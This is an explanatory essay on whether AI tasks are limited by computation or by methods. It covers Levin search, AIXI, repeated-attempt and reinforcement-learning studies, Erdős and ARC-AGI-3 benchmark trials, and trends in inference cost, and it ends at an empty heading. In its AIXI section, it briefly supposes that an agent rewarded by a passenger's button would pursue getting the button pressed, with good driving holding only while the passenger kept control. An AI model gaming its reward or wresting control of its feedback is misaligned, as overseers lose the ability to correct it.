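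Chess needs its own program, but Leonid Levin found a single method that works for any task with a checker. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they produce. A program that is l bits long gets a share 2^(−l) of the running time, so each extra bit halves its share. If some program A can solve the task in time T(A), the search will find a solution within about

2^(length of A) × T(A).

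*Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) states as a theorem that every search problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a comparatively small addition. Levin published the theorem in 1973 without explaining how to build the algorithm. He recalls that Kolmogorov found this optimality too abstract and was more interested in another result in the 1973 paper.

Kolmogorov had a point, because the constant factor can be enormous. A supercomputer-year is about 2^93 operations. If the right program needs 10^10 operations to produce its answer and check it, the year provides about 10^18, or 2^60, times as many operations as that program needs. The search can therefore find programs of up to 60 bits, which is fewer than eight characters of ordinary text.

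Levin doubts that the factor has to be so large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. That method would have to waste very few bits, since each wasted bit doubles the time. He leaves open whether there is a search method that nobody can speed up even tenfold.

The argument is suggestive, but people also prove theorems with the help of what earlier mathematicians wrote. Ray Solomonoff, another founder of the theory, saw that experience can shorten the program a search has to find. Suppose the solution consists of ten parts that take 20 bits each to write from scratch, so the search has to cover 200 bits. If the search starts with a library of 64 useful parts that includes these ten, 6 bits are enough to identify each part, and the total falls to 60 bits. Achille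 and Soatto prove a general version of this result, in which every bit of information that the training data share with the solution can halve the search time, so 20 shared bits can speed up the search as much as a machine about a million times faster.

Marcus Hutter tried to remove Levin's large factor altogether. On large enough problems, the algorithm in his *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. The algorithm first has to search through proofs to find that program, which takes the same amount of time however large the problem is. This search takes so long that no real user would ever reach a problem large enough to make it negligible.

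### Could we make an infinitely fast computer intelligent?

Some people claim that we would not know how to make even an infinitely fast computer behave intelligently. This goes further than Lumifer's argument about a billion dollars of hardware. The usual reply is AIXI, a description of an ideal agent in a few lines of mathematics. Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

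In each cycle, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. Before each action, it considers every program that could be generating what it has observed so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, so a program that is ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. It then works out which plan would bring the most reward on average across these weighted programs, and takes the first action of that plan.

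AIXI has a technical flaw as a reply to the claim. It is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, even one that did any finite number of steps in an instant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that a program can't even approach AIXI's choices by running for longer and longer, partly because two actions may be exactly equal in value and no finite calculation can always establish that. However, they also constructed a version that is as close to optimal as anyone likes and that a program can approach this way. The program can give a provisional answer at any time, and that answer eventually becomes good, but the user can't know when it has.

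An infinitely fast computer could also run AIXItl, a limited version of AIXI described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). By Hutter's measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent whose program has up to l bits and takes up to t steps per cycle, provided there is a proof that the agent never overrates its prospects. Each cycle takes time of the order t × 2^l. On an infinitely fast computer, we could set t and l as high as we liked. On Colossus 2, with t at 10^10, a cycle lasting a year would again limit l to about 60 bits.

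So the claim can't be defended by appealing to computability. Specifying the goal is a more serious problem for the reply. Hutter writes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is hard even to say exactly what those tasks are. AIXI avoids this difficulty because it is defined to receive a reward from outside. In chess, the programmer can give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For driving, a passenger could press a button when the car does well. AIXI would then work out how to get the button pressed, which would amount to driving well only as long as the passenger judged correctly and stayed in control of the button.

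MIRI's example, the program that fills the universe with diamond, is difficult for the same reason. Nobody has a reward signal that measures the amount of diamond in the universe, and an infinitely fast computer wouldn't provide one. The agent could instead value outcomes directly, but researchers are still working out how to do that. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appears to be the first rigorous general treatment of such goals for agents like AIXI, which Hutter proposed 25 years earlier.

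Feedback can also fail to reach the agent. Which programs count as short depends on the programming language, and a bad choice of language can leave AIXI with a strong initial belief that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward for ever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as its reward is tolerable, even if something else would be much better. Because AIXI never tries the alternative, it never gets the feedback that would correct its belief.

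The claim is therefore false for tasks where we can specify the goal and the agent gets enough feedback, because we know in principle what to run on an infinitely fast computer to do them. It may well be true for tasks like MIRI's.

### Why "vast compute" needs a number

If we set no limit on computation, every task with a checker is hardware-limited, like perfect chess, because a program can try every possible answer. Anyone who claims that a task needs only "vast compute" must therefore specify how much.

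This helps with the dispute between Moravec and McCarthy. Moravec remarked that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, which is roughly true of tasks whose answers a program can check, given unlimited computation. McCarthy was considering a machine a billion times faster than those of 1976, which would let an exponential search handle only 30 more switches.

The exact limit on computation matters a great deal for some methods and very little for others. Raising it from 10^28 to 10^40 FLOP lets an exponential search handle 133 switches instead of 93, so a task that needs 300 is still software-limited. If the computation required grows as n^3, the same increase makes the largest solvable problem 10,000 times bigger, and many tasks may change from software-limited to hardware-limited. People who disagree about whether "more compute" would be enough may just have different amounts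 in mind, especially if they are talking about learning methods.

A definition that ignores running time also leaves no role for learning. Achille and Soatto show that without a penalty for time, brute force gives the best possible results. They worry that larger models with access to a checker could get better test scores by brute force while gaining little insight. They suggest measuring success per unit of time or computation.

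### When information is missing

Some tasks are out of reach because nobody has the information that would settle the answer. Shannon noted that chess players see everything that has happened in the game, unlike players of cards or of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces. Unlimited computation can find the strategy that does best on average against the possible hidden positions, but it can't determine which position is the real one.

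Secret messages show the difference between missing information and missing computation. Suppose somebody encrypts a ten-letter word by shifting each letter by a random amount, and then burns the list of shifts. There are only 1.4 × 10^14 possible lists, so a computer can easily try them all. But this produces every ten-letter string, including every ten-letter word, and nothing in the message shows which is right. If a long message in ordinary English is encrypted with a modern 128-bit key instead, the wrong keys produce gibberish, so a program can recognise the right one. But there are 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and trying them all would take over 30 billion supercomputer-years at one operation per key. Colossus 2 couldn't read either message, but an infinitely fast computer could read the second.

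Computation can sometimes replace observation. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine the result of every game. Nobody has rules like that for the worm with 302 neurons, so biologists had to measure how its neurons affect each other. Most practical problems require some computation and some observation. Achille and Soatto's theory assumes there is a way to check answers, and they say it leaves out the common case in which a system must also learn from data what counts as a good answer.

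If a year on a supercomputer is not enough for a task, the task may require more information rather than a new method. The result also depends on what data come with the machine. For example, the training test for Georgian translation succeeds only if somebody supplies the Georgian texts. Missing information is one reason to agree with Genewein and colleagues that even an AI far more capable than people would not be omnipotent.

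The two-year research programme in biology depends on information of this kind. A computer can propose experiments and analyse their results very quickly, but it cannot make cells grow faster. If the only way to test a research plan is to carry it out, 23,000 attempts would take 23,000 laboratories two years, or one laboratory 46,000 years.

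## What present AI systems do when given very large budgets

Nobody has given a model a year on Colossus 2 for a single task, and the closest real trials of the run test are much smaller. In these trials, researchers let a trained model attempt problems many times or for a long time, and count how many it solves. The most expensive trial below, an experiment in mathematics, cost over $220,000, which would rent Colossus 2 for about six minutes at two dollars per chip-hour.

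### Thousands of attempts by small models

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much better language models do through repeated attempts alone. It allowed up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt per problem to 7.1% with 10,000.

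DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open Chinese model, fixed 15.9% of a set of real bugs in published software when given one attempt at each, and 56% when given 250. The software's own tests checked the fixes. The best system of the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43% with a single attempt at each.

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks the coverage c after k attempts roughly follows

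c ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two results for software faults gives about 76% after 10,000 attempts and needs nearly 900,000 attempts to reach 90%. It also approaches 100% eventually, whatever the problems are, so it can't tell us whether some of them are beyond the model.

Eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code. If so, the failure is like that of the model with no Georgian in its training data, and more suitable data would fix it without any new method. The budget was also not large for such a model. If each answer is a thousand tokens long, 10,000 attempts at a problem take the largest Pythia model about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or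 ten minutes on one AI chip.

The gains in these trials also depended heavily on the checker. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts and 98.44% within 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer without knowing the solution, by taking the most common answer or by having another model score the answers, a hundred times as much computation raised the best result only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

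### Rare successes and new abilities

Developers now build repeated attempts into training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the correct ones more likely. This has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming. But the training may only make models succeed more often at problems they could already solve once in a thousand attempts. If so, its main benefit is to save computation at inference, and a user could get the same results by running the old model many more times. If the training adds new abilities, a model's failure after many attempts is weaker evidence about the limits of existing methods.

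Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

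A model that makes many attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school problems, the original model correctly answered 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve.

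Later work has qualified this conclusion without overturning it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports it for arithmetic, where training changed the model's choice of output but not its internal representation of errors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a trained model began its 16 answers to a competition problem in only about three different ways, while the original model rarely began two alike. This loss of variety may explain why original models do better than trained ones when both have many attempts. But making the original model favour the answers it was already likely to give did not consistently reproduce the gain from training, so training seems to do more than that.

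Ordinary reinforcement learning also can't improve a model that never succeeds, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got around this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using a programming language they invented based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player builds factories that sort robots. A model with four billion parameters solved none of their 100 test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. They then gave partial credit for every test case a program passed, before going back to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model learned to solve the whole family.

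More attempts alone probably don't explain this. Training used 768 attempts per step for 450 steps, or about 470 for each of the 742 training problems, which is less than four times the 128 that had produced nothing. The task failed the run test at that budget and passed the training test. But passing required a checker that could give partial credit, which many tasks don't have.

Models that use tools may also gain new abilities from reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 questions that need two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then the director's nationality. Each model had 64 attempts at each question. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the original never had, and lost one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues regard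 this as a real expansion, but if neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On 100 mathematics problems left out of training, the model gained three and lost three.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves steps a model can already do, until the model can combine them into solutions it never produced before. This explanation fits most of these results. In the 400-step example above, too, a better success rate at each step makes the whole task achievable. Yue and colleagues and Sun and colleagues could therefore both be right, because a model can do a new task without learning a new step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, also concludes that the result depends on how close the original model already is to doing the task.

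### Sixty-eight open problems

Brown and colleagues used problems with known answers, but Epoch AI has since tried something close to the run test on unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult. At the time, 652 of the site's 1,217 questions were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. Each attempt ends after $300 of computation or 72 hours.

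Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports one attempt by each of five models at every conjecture. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each, almost twice the limit, because their software used the prices of a cheaper model. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices.

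Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and solved three more conjectures. One was a question that Erdős raised in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. He asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it need not be, in one attempt that cost $405 and another that cost $1,384.

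Raising the total from two solved conjectures to five took over $220,000 of computation across all attempts, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run. Astra solved one of the five in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It solved Erdős's question from 1931 in two of four attempts, and each of the other two conjectures in one of three. It made between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 of the remaining conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and solved none of them.

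These failures are weak evidence of what a year on a supercomputer would achieve. If Astra had a one in five chance of solving a conjecture in a single attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time. Some of the 56 may be like the two that it solved only once in three attempts, and others may be far harder. The money for a year on Colossus 2 would pay for about a million $300 attempts at each of the 63 conjectures that Astra left unsolved. With that many attempts, Astra would almost certainly solve even a conjecture that it had a one in 10,000 chance of solving each time, and the Lean checker would verify the proof. Nobody knows how many of the 63 it has at least that chance of solving.

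Some of the failures may also have little to do with mathematical ability, since a model could find a good argument and run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page written proof. Putting that proof into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised.

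Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, five by Astra in Epoch's trials and 12 by other people. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) attributes to a different model. The 12 later results therefore don't show that Astra would have succeeded with more computation. Astra's failures were still a poor guide to what AI would do two months later, though 51 conjectures remained open.

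Sometimes a problem seems beyond existing models only because nobody has properly tried them on it. Epoch AI keeps another collection of unsolved mathematics problems, and in 2026 two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, three other models could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own software. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes a similar case in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a Claude Fable model proved one of Astra's results after OpenAI had announced it. These later successes are less impressive than the first, because knowing that a problem has a solution within reach helps a great deal.

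### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took, so a model scores badly if it wins by trying everything. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

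ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Both used ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to the games and controls how much of its earlier work the model can access. Astra scored 99.9% in a different harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives the score and the cost at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

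| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| very high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

This trial is one of the clearest from 2026 on how a single model's success varies with effort and cost. In the Standard harness, the cheapest run got the best score, probably because a model that thinks longer before each action wastes fewer actions. Cost is therefore a poor measure of reasoning effort. From low effort upwards, the score keeps rising, but by smaller and smaller steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical when models get more time to reason.

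With better memory, Astra scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning. Anyone who extrapolated that curve in September might have concluded that the same model would never get far beyond 65%, however long it reasoned. A curve that levels off shows the model's limit in that particular software, and the limit may be much higher in different software.

Faster hardware or more training can't explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, because the model is the same and the better runs cost less. The gap comes from what the model retains. In the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. OpenAI's tools also preserve its private reasoning between requests and condense a long history to fit in its working memory. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's tools.

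OpenAI had found the same weakness two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, which raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as much output. OpenAI wants its models to look good, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the diagnosis.

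More elaborate software raised the scores further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games. It also reports 50.2% for GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test. The budgets differ, and developers can study the public games, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the official ones.

Software of this kind can also contain its makers' knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's memory tools, by contrast, serve any long task, and ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games.

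For the thought experiment, the memory tools count as routine engineering, since OpenAI already used them in its own products. A low score in the Standard harness therefore doesn't mean that a task is software-limited. But more computation could not have replaced the missing memory, because a model that keeps losing track of what it has learned will still do so on a faster machine.

The rise from below 1% to 62.7% is harder to explain. Different models produced the two scores, so the rise doesn't show the effect of giving one system a larger budget. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, the largest data centre would grow only 1.8-fold in six months, but OpenAI may have increased its own spending on training by much more than that. It may also have used better training methods or trained the newer model on similar games, which became public in March. The scores show that models improved very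 quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from hardware.

Larger budgets for playing the games probably explain little of the improvement over the first models. A forum post on Elektrine gives costs of $2,200 to $8,900 for those models' runs in March. If those figures are right, Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost between three and twelve times as much. The March models could barely play the games, so spending that much more on them probably would not have brought them near 62.7%.

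### How well failure has predicted failure

In 2025, GPT-5 Pro tried 48 problems from the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved six in one run and eight across two. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in between, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Together with the results for ARC-AGI-3, this shows that a model's failure has recently been a very poor guide to what the best model could do six months or a year later.

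That does not make it a poor guide to what the same model would do with more money. In most of these cases, developers had trained a new model or improved the software around an old one, and in a few, someone had asked the right question. Giving an unchanged model more computation helped Brown and colleagues a great deal, because their models often had a small chance of success on any one attempt and their programming and proof tasks had a checker. With extra computation, Astra solved three more of Erdős's conjectures at about eleven times the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom take this as a sign that more spending produces more solutions, but they want a systematic study before anyone says how fast the number grows.

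Failures probably disappear more slowly in general than these examples suggest. People who design AI tests want them to be difficult but not hopeless, since a test on which every model scores zero for ten years is of little use. ARC-AGI-3 also consists of games with fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, and the mathematics problems all have answers that a program can check. Nobody has comparable results for something like the two-year research programme in biology. If a model failed at that today, the recent record in mathematics and games would be weak evidence that its successor would succeed next year.

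The budgets also fall far short of the one in the thought experiment. GPT-5 Pro had two attempts at each FrontierMath problem, which are too few to tell whether it had a small chance of solving many of the problems that Astra now solves, or no chance at all. Epoch AI could find out by giving GPT-5 Pro 10,000 attempts at each of those problems, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a supercomputer-year.

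## The reply from falling costs

jacob_cannell told Lumifer that a big enough supercomputer could run an AGI, but not economically. An easy next step is to argue that computation keeps getting cheaper, so once a machine can do a task at any price, the price will fall until the task is ordinary. A year's rent for Colossus 2 comes to nearly $20 billion, but on this argument the same work will one day cost about as much as a laptop.

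This reasoning is sound for as long as prices keep falling, but "one day" could be four years away or fifty. Suppose a task costs C dollars now, buyers can afford B dollars, and the price falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the price is C / r^t, which reaches B when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

The table gives the wait until a task costs $1,000, for a task that costs $1 billion today and for one that takes a whole supercomputer-year:

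| Yearly factor of decline, r | From $1 billion | From $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 41 years | 50 years |
| 3 | 12.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 10 | 6 years | 7.3 years |
| 50 | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |

The starting cost C matters much less than r, because a wrong value of r can add decades to the wait. If C is ten times higher than expected, the wait grows by one year at r = 10 and by about seven years at r = 1.4.

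The wait also depends on B. A small business can pay $1,000 for the task, but people will start giving it to machines as soon as machines cost less than human labour. If a two-year biology research programme costs $1 million in salaries, a machine that does it for slightly less is already competitive. Raising B from $1,000 to $1 million reduces C/B from a million to a thousand for the billion-dollar task, which halves the wait.

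### Hardware by itself

If nobody improves the program, r is the factor by which price-performance grows each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the price-performance of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, doubled about every two years, which makes r about 1.4. Less precise number formats added as much as another factor of ten, but chipmakers can't keep cutting precision for long, because they have already gone from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones.

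Longer records give a similar figure. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on Epoch AI research, the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate, the cost of the billion-dollar task would take 34 years to fall to $1,000.

The 3.3-fold yearly growth of the largest data centre comes largely from companies spending more money, which makes a big computation possible sooner but doesn't make it cheaper.

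If a task needs only more computation and no change to the program, the reply implies that falling hardware costs will bring it to an ordinary price in roughly 35 to 40 years. People who expect that within a decade are counting on something besides cheaper chips.

### What a given result costs

Prices for AI have fallen much faster than hardware prices. Companies charge for language models by the token, and in 2025 Epoch AI published a study of these prices. It measured how quickly the price per token had fallen for models that could reach given scores on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls had all happened in the latest year and was less sure that those would last.

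Models that reason at length before answering can be cheap per token but expensive per question, because they use many tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest prices on offer. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. Using only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, they estimated that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year for PhD-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year for competition mathematics.

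They estimated a 4.7-fold fall in the cost of fixing real software bugs, but the estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

*The plunging price of thought* (2026), a later study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for Epoch AI, also counts the tokens. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess puzzles. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The most striking example comes from the science questions. Roodman and Bye report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that an o3 model from January 2025 could reach a certain score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents, about 1/725 of the price.

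The decline also slows with time. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The formula assumes a constant r, so it needs adjusting. If the rate falls steadily from 75 to 4.7 over two years and then stays there, a millionfold fall in cost takes about seven years, compared with 5.4 years at a constant rate of 13-fold a year. It takes longer if the rate keeps falling after the first two years.

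Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a far lower figure. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so an index that follows each model's own price fell only 7% a year. Most of the improvement comes from better models released at about the old price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's general ability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks and calculated how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. That price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) between January 2025 and July 2026, which makes r about 1.7.

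Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026, although the interval for those months is wide enough to include a moderate one.

| Study | What it follows | r | Time for a millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token at equal ability, all models | 1.7 | 27 years |
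| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 | 6 to 9 years |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13 | 5.4 years |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given benchmark score | 9 to 900 | 2 to 6 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study tracks. Zhu's index covers everything on sale, including models that no careful buyer would choose. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Their approach suits the reply from falling costs better, because the reply needs only one cheap way of doing a task. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, its price still fell just 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

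Differences in token use may explain some of the remaining gap. A newer model might reach the old score with far fewer tokens, and an index of prices per token would not reflect that saving. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but had only one measurement of each model's token use, made in the summer of 2026, and could not tell from the data whether that price had risen or fallen. An earlier version of the paper claimed a result for completed tasks, but Zhu has withdrawn that claim.

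The benchmarks probably explain some of it too. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a well-known test, which makes that test cheaper to pass without making other work cheaper. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this problem, and Zhu found signs of it in six of the nine benchmarks the study could check. Without those six, the estimates of r fall to about 1.4 or 1.5, hardly more than cheaper chips alone would give.

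For work that resembles a popular test, an r of about 10 is a reasonable estimate from the last few years. For other work, r could plausibly be nearer 2 or 3, in which case a billion-dollar task would take 13 to 20 years to fall to an ordinary price.

### What lies behind the falling prices

All these figures combine the effects of cheaper hardware, better methods and changes in profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so many companies can sell the same model and none can charge much more than it costs to run. Among the best open models, the cost of a given score fell a little under fivefold a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and they attribute the remaining factor of roughly three to better methods. When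 they included closed models, costs fell faster by a further factor of 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics, and they attribute this difference to shrinking margins.

The split between savings from hardware and from better methods is rough. When the estimate includes every open model in the data, not just the best value at each date, the cost of a given science score falls only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the saving from hardware alone and would leave no saving to attribute to better methods.

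Profit margins matter for the formula because a company can give up its profit only once. Suppose prices fell 13-fold a year for three years, about 2,200-fold in all, and part of that fall came from competition cutting prices from five times the running cost to the running cost itself. Technical progress would then account for a 440-fold fall, or 7.6-fold a year, so extrapolating the 13-fold rate would be too optimistic. Emberson and Roodman suggest a premium of this kind as one reason prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new level, though they didn't test the idea.

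There is room for large cuts in cost. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Fable model cost about 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 and that OpenAI was considering steep price reductions. Without any technical progress, some customers had cut their bills by up to 95%, or 20-fold, by sending simple work to cheaper models.

Subsidies distort prices too. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies can sell at a loss because investors cover the difference. If they are doing so, prices have fallen further than costs, and some of the decline could reverse.

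Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times more of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last, because users pay for inference every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over many users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price per use of any new ability drops quickly, however high it starts. Both points seem right. A company that always wants the best results will keep paying high prices, but one that is satisfied with today's quality can wait for the price to fall.

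Affordable AI has also kept improving as costs at the top have risen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted a model's success only if the model cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. The length of the tasks that models could usually complete grew just as fast with this cap as without it.

### ARC-AGI-1

The cost of matching an AI demonstration can fall quickly, as results on ARC-AGI-1 show. This test, the first of the ARC Prize tests, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, far above any earlier model. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of that run at about $3,000 per task, and ARC Prize later thought it might have been ten times higher. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for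 $0.52 per task, a result that ARC Prize verified.

The cost fell from $3,000 to $0.52, a factor of about 5,800. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available by March 2026, about fifteen months after o3's run, so r was roughly 1,000 a year. At r = 10 the same fall would have taken almost four years, and with cheaper hardware alone it would have taken about 26 years.

Starting from $3,000 makes the fall in price look steeper than it was, because OpenAI paid a great deal for the last few points of that score. It also ran o3 at a setting that used 1/172 of the computation, which cost about $20 per task and still scored 75.7%. From $20 to $0.52, the price fell about 19-fold a year, and the final score was much better. Both values of r are for the same test over the same fifteen months. If the first success at a task comes from enormous brute force, much of the early fall in price comes from no longer using that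 much computation.

Almost none of the fall in price came from running o3 on cheaper machines. Google trained a new model with better methods and probably more practice at puzzles of this kind. The fall in price therefore doesn't show that o3's task was limited only by hardware and became ordinary once machines got faster. People also improved the software, and the reply from falling costs depends on their continuing to do so.

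Developers also have to pay for training, and the price per task covers that cost only to the extent that they spread it over many uses. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies can afford this because one model does thousands of kinds of work for millions of people. A rare task will get cheaper if general models happen to improve at it, but it might stay expensive for a long time if it needs its own system.

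### When waiting beats starting

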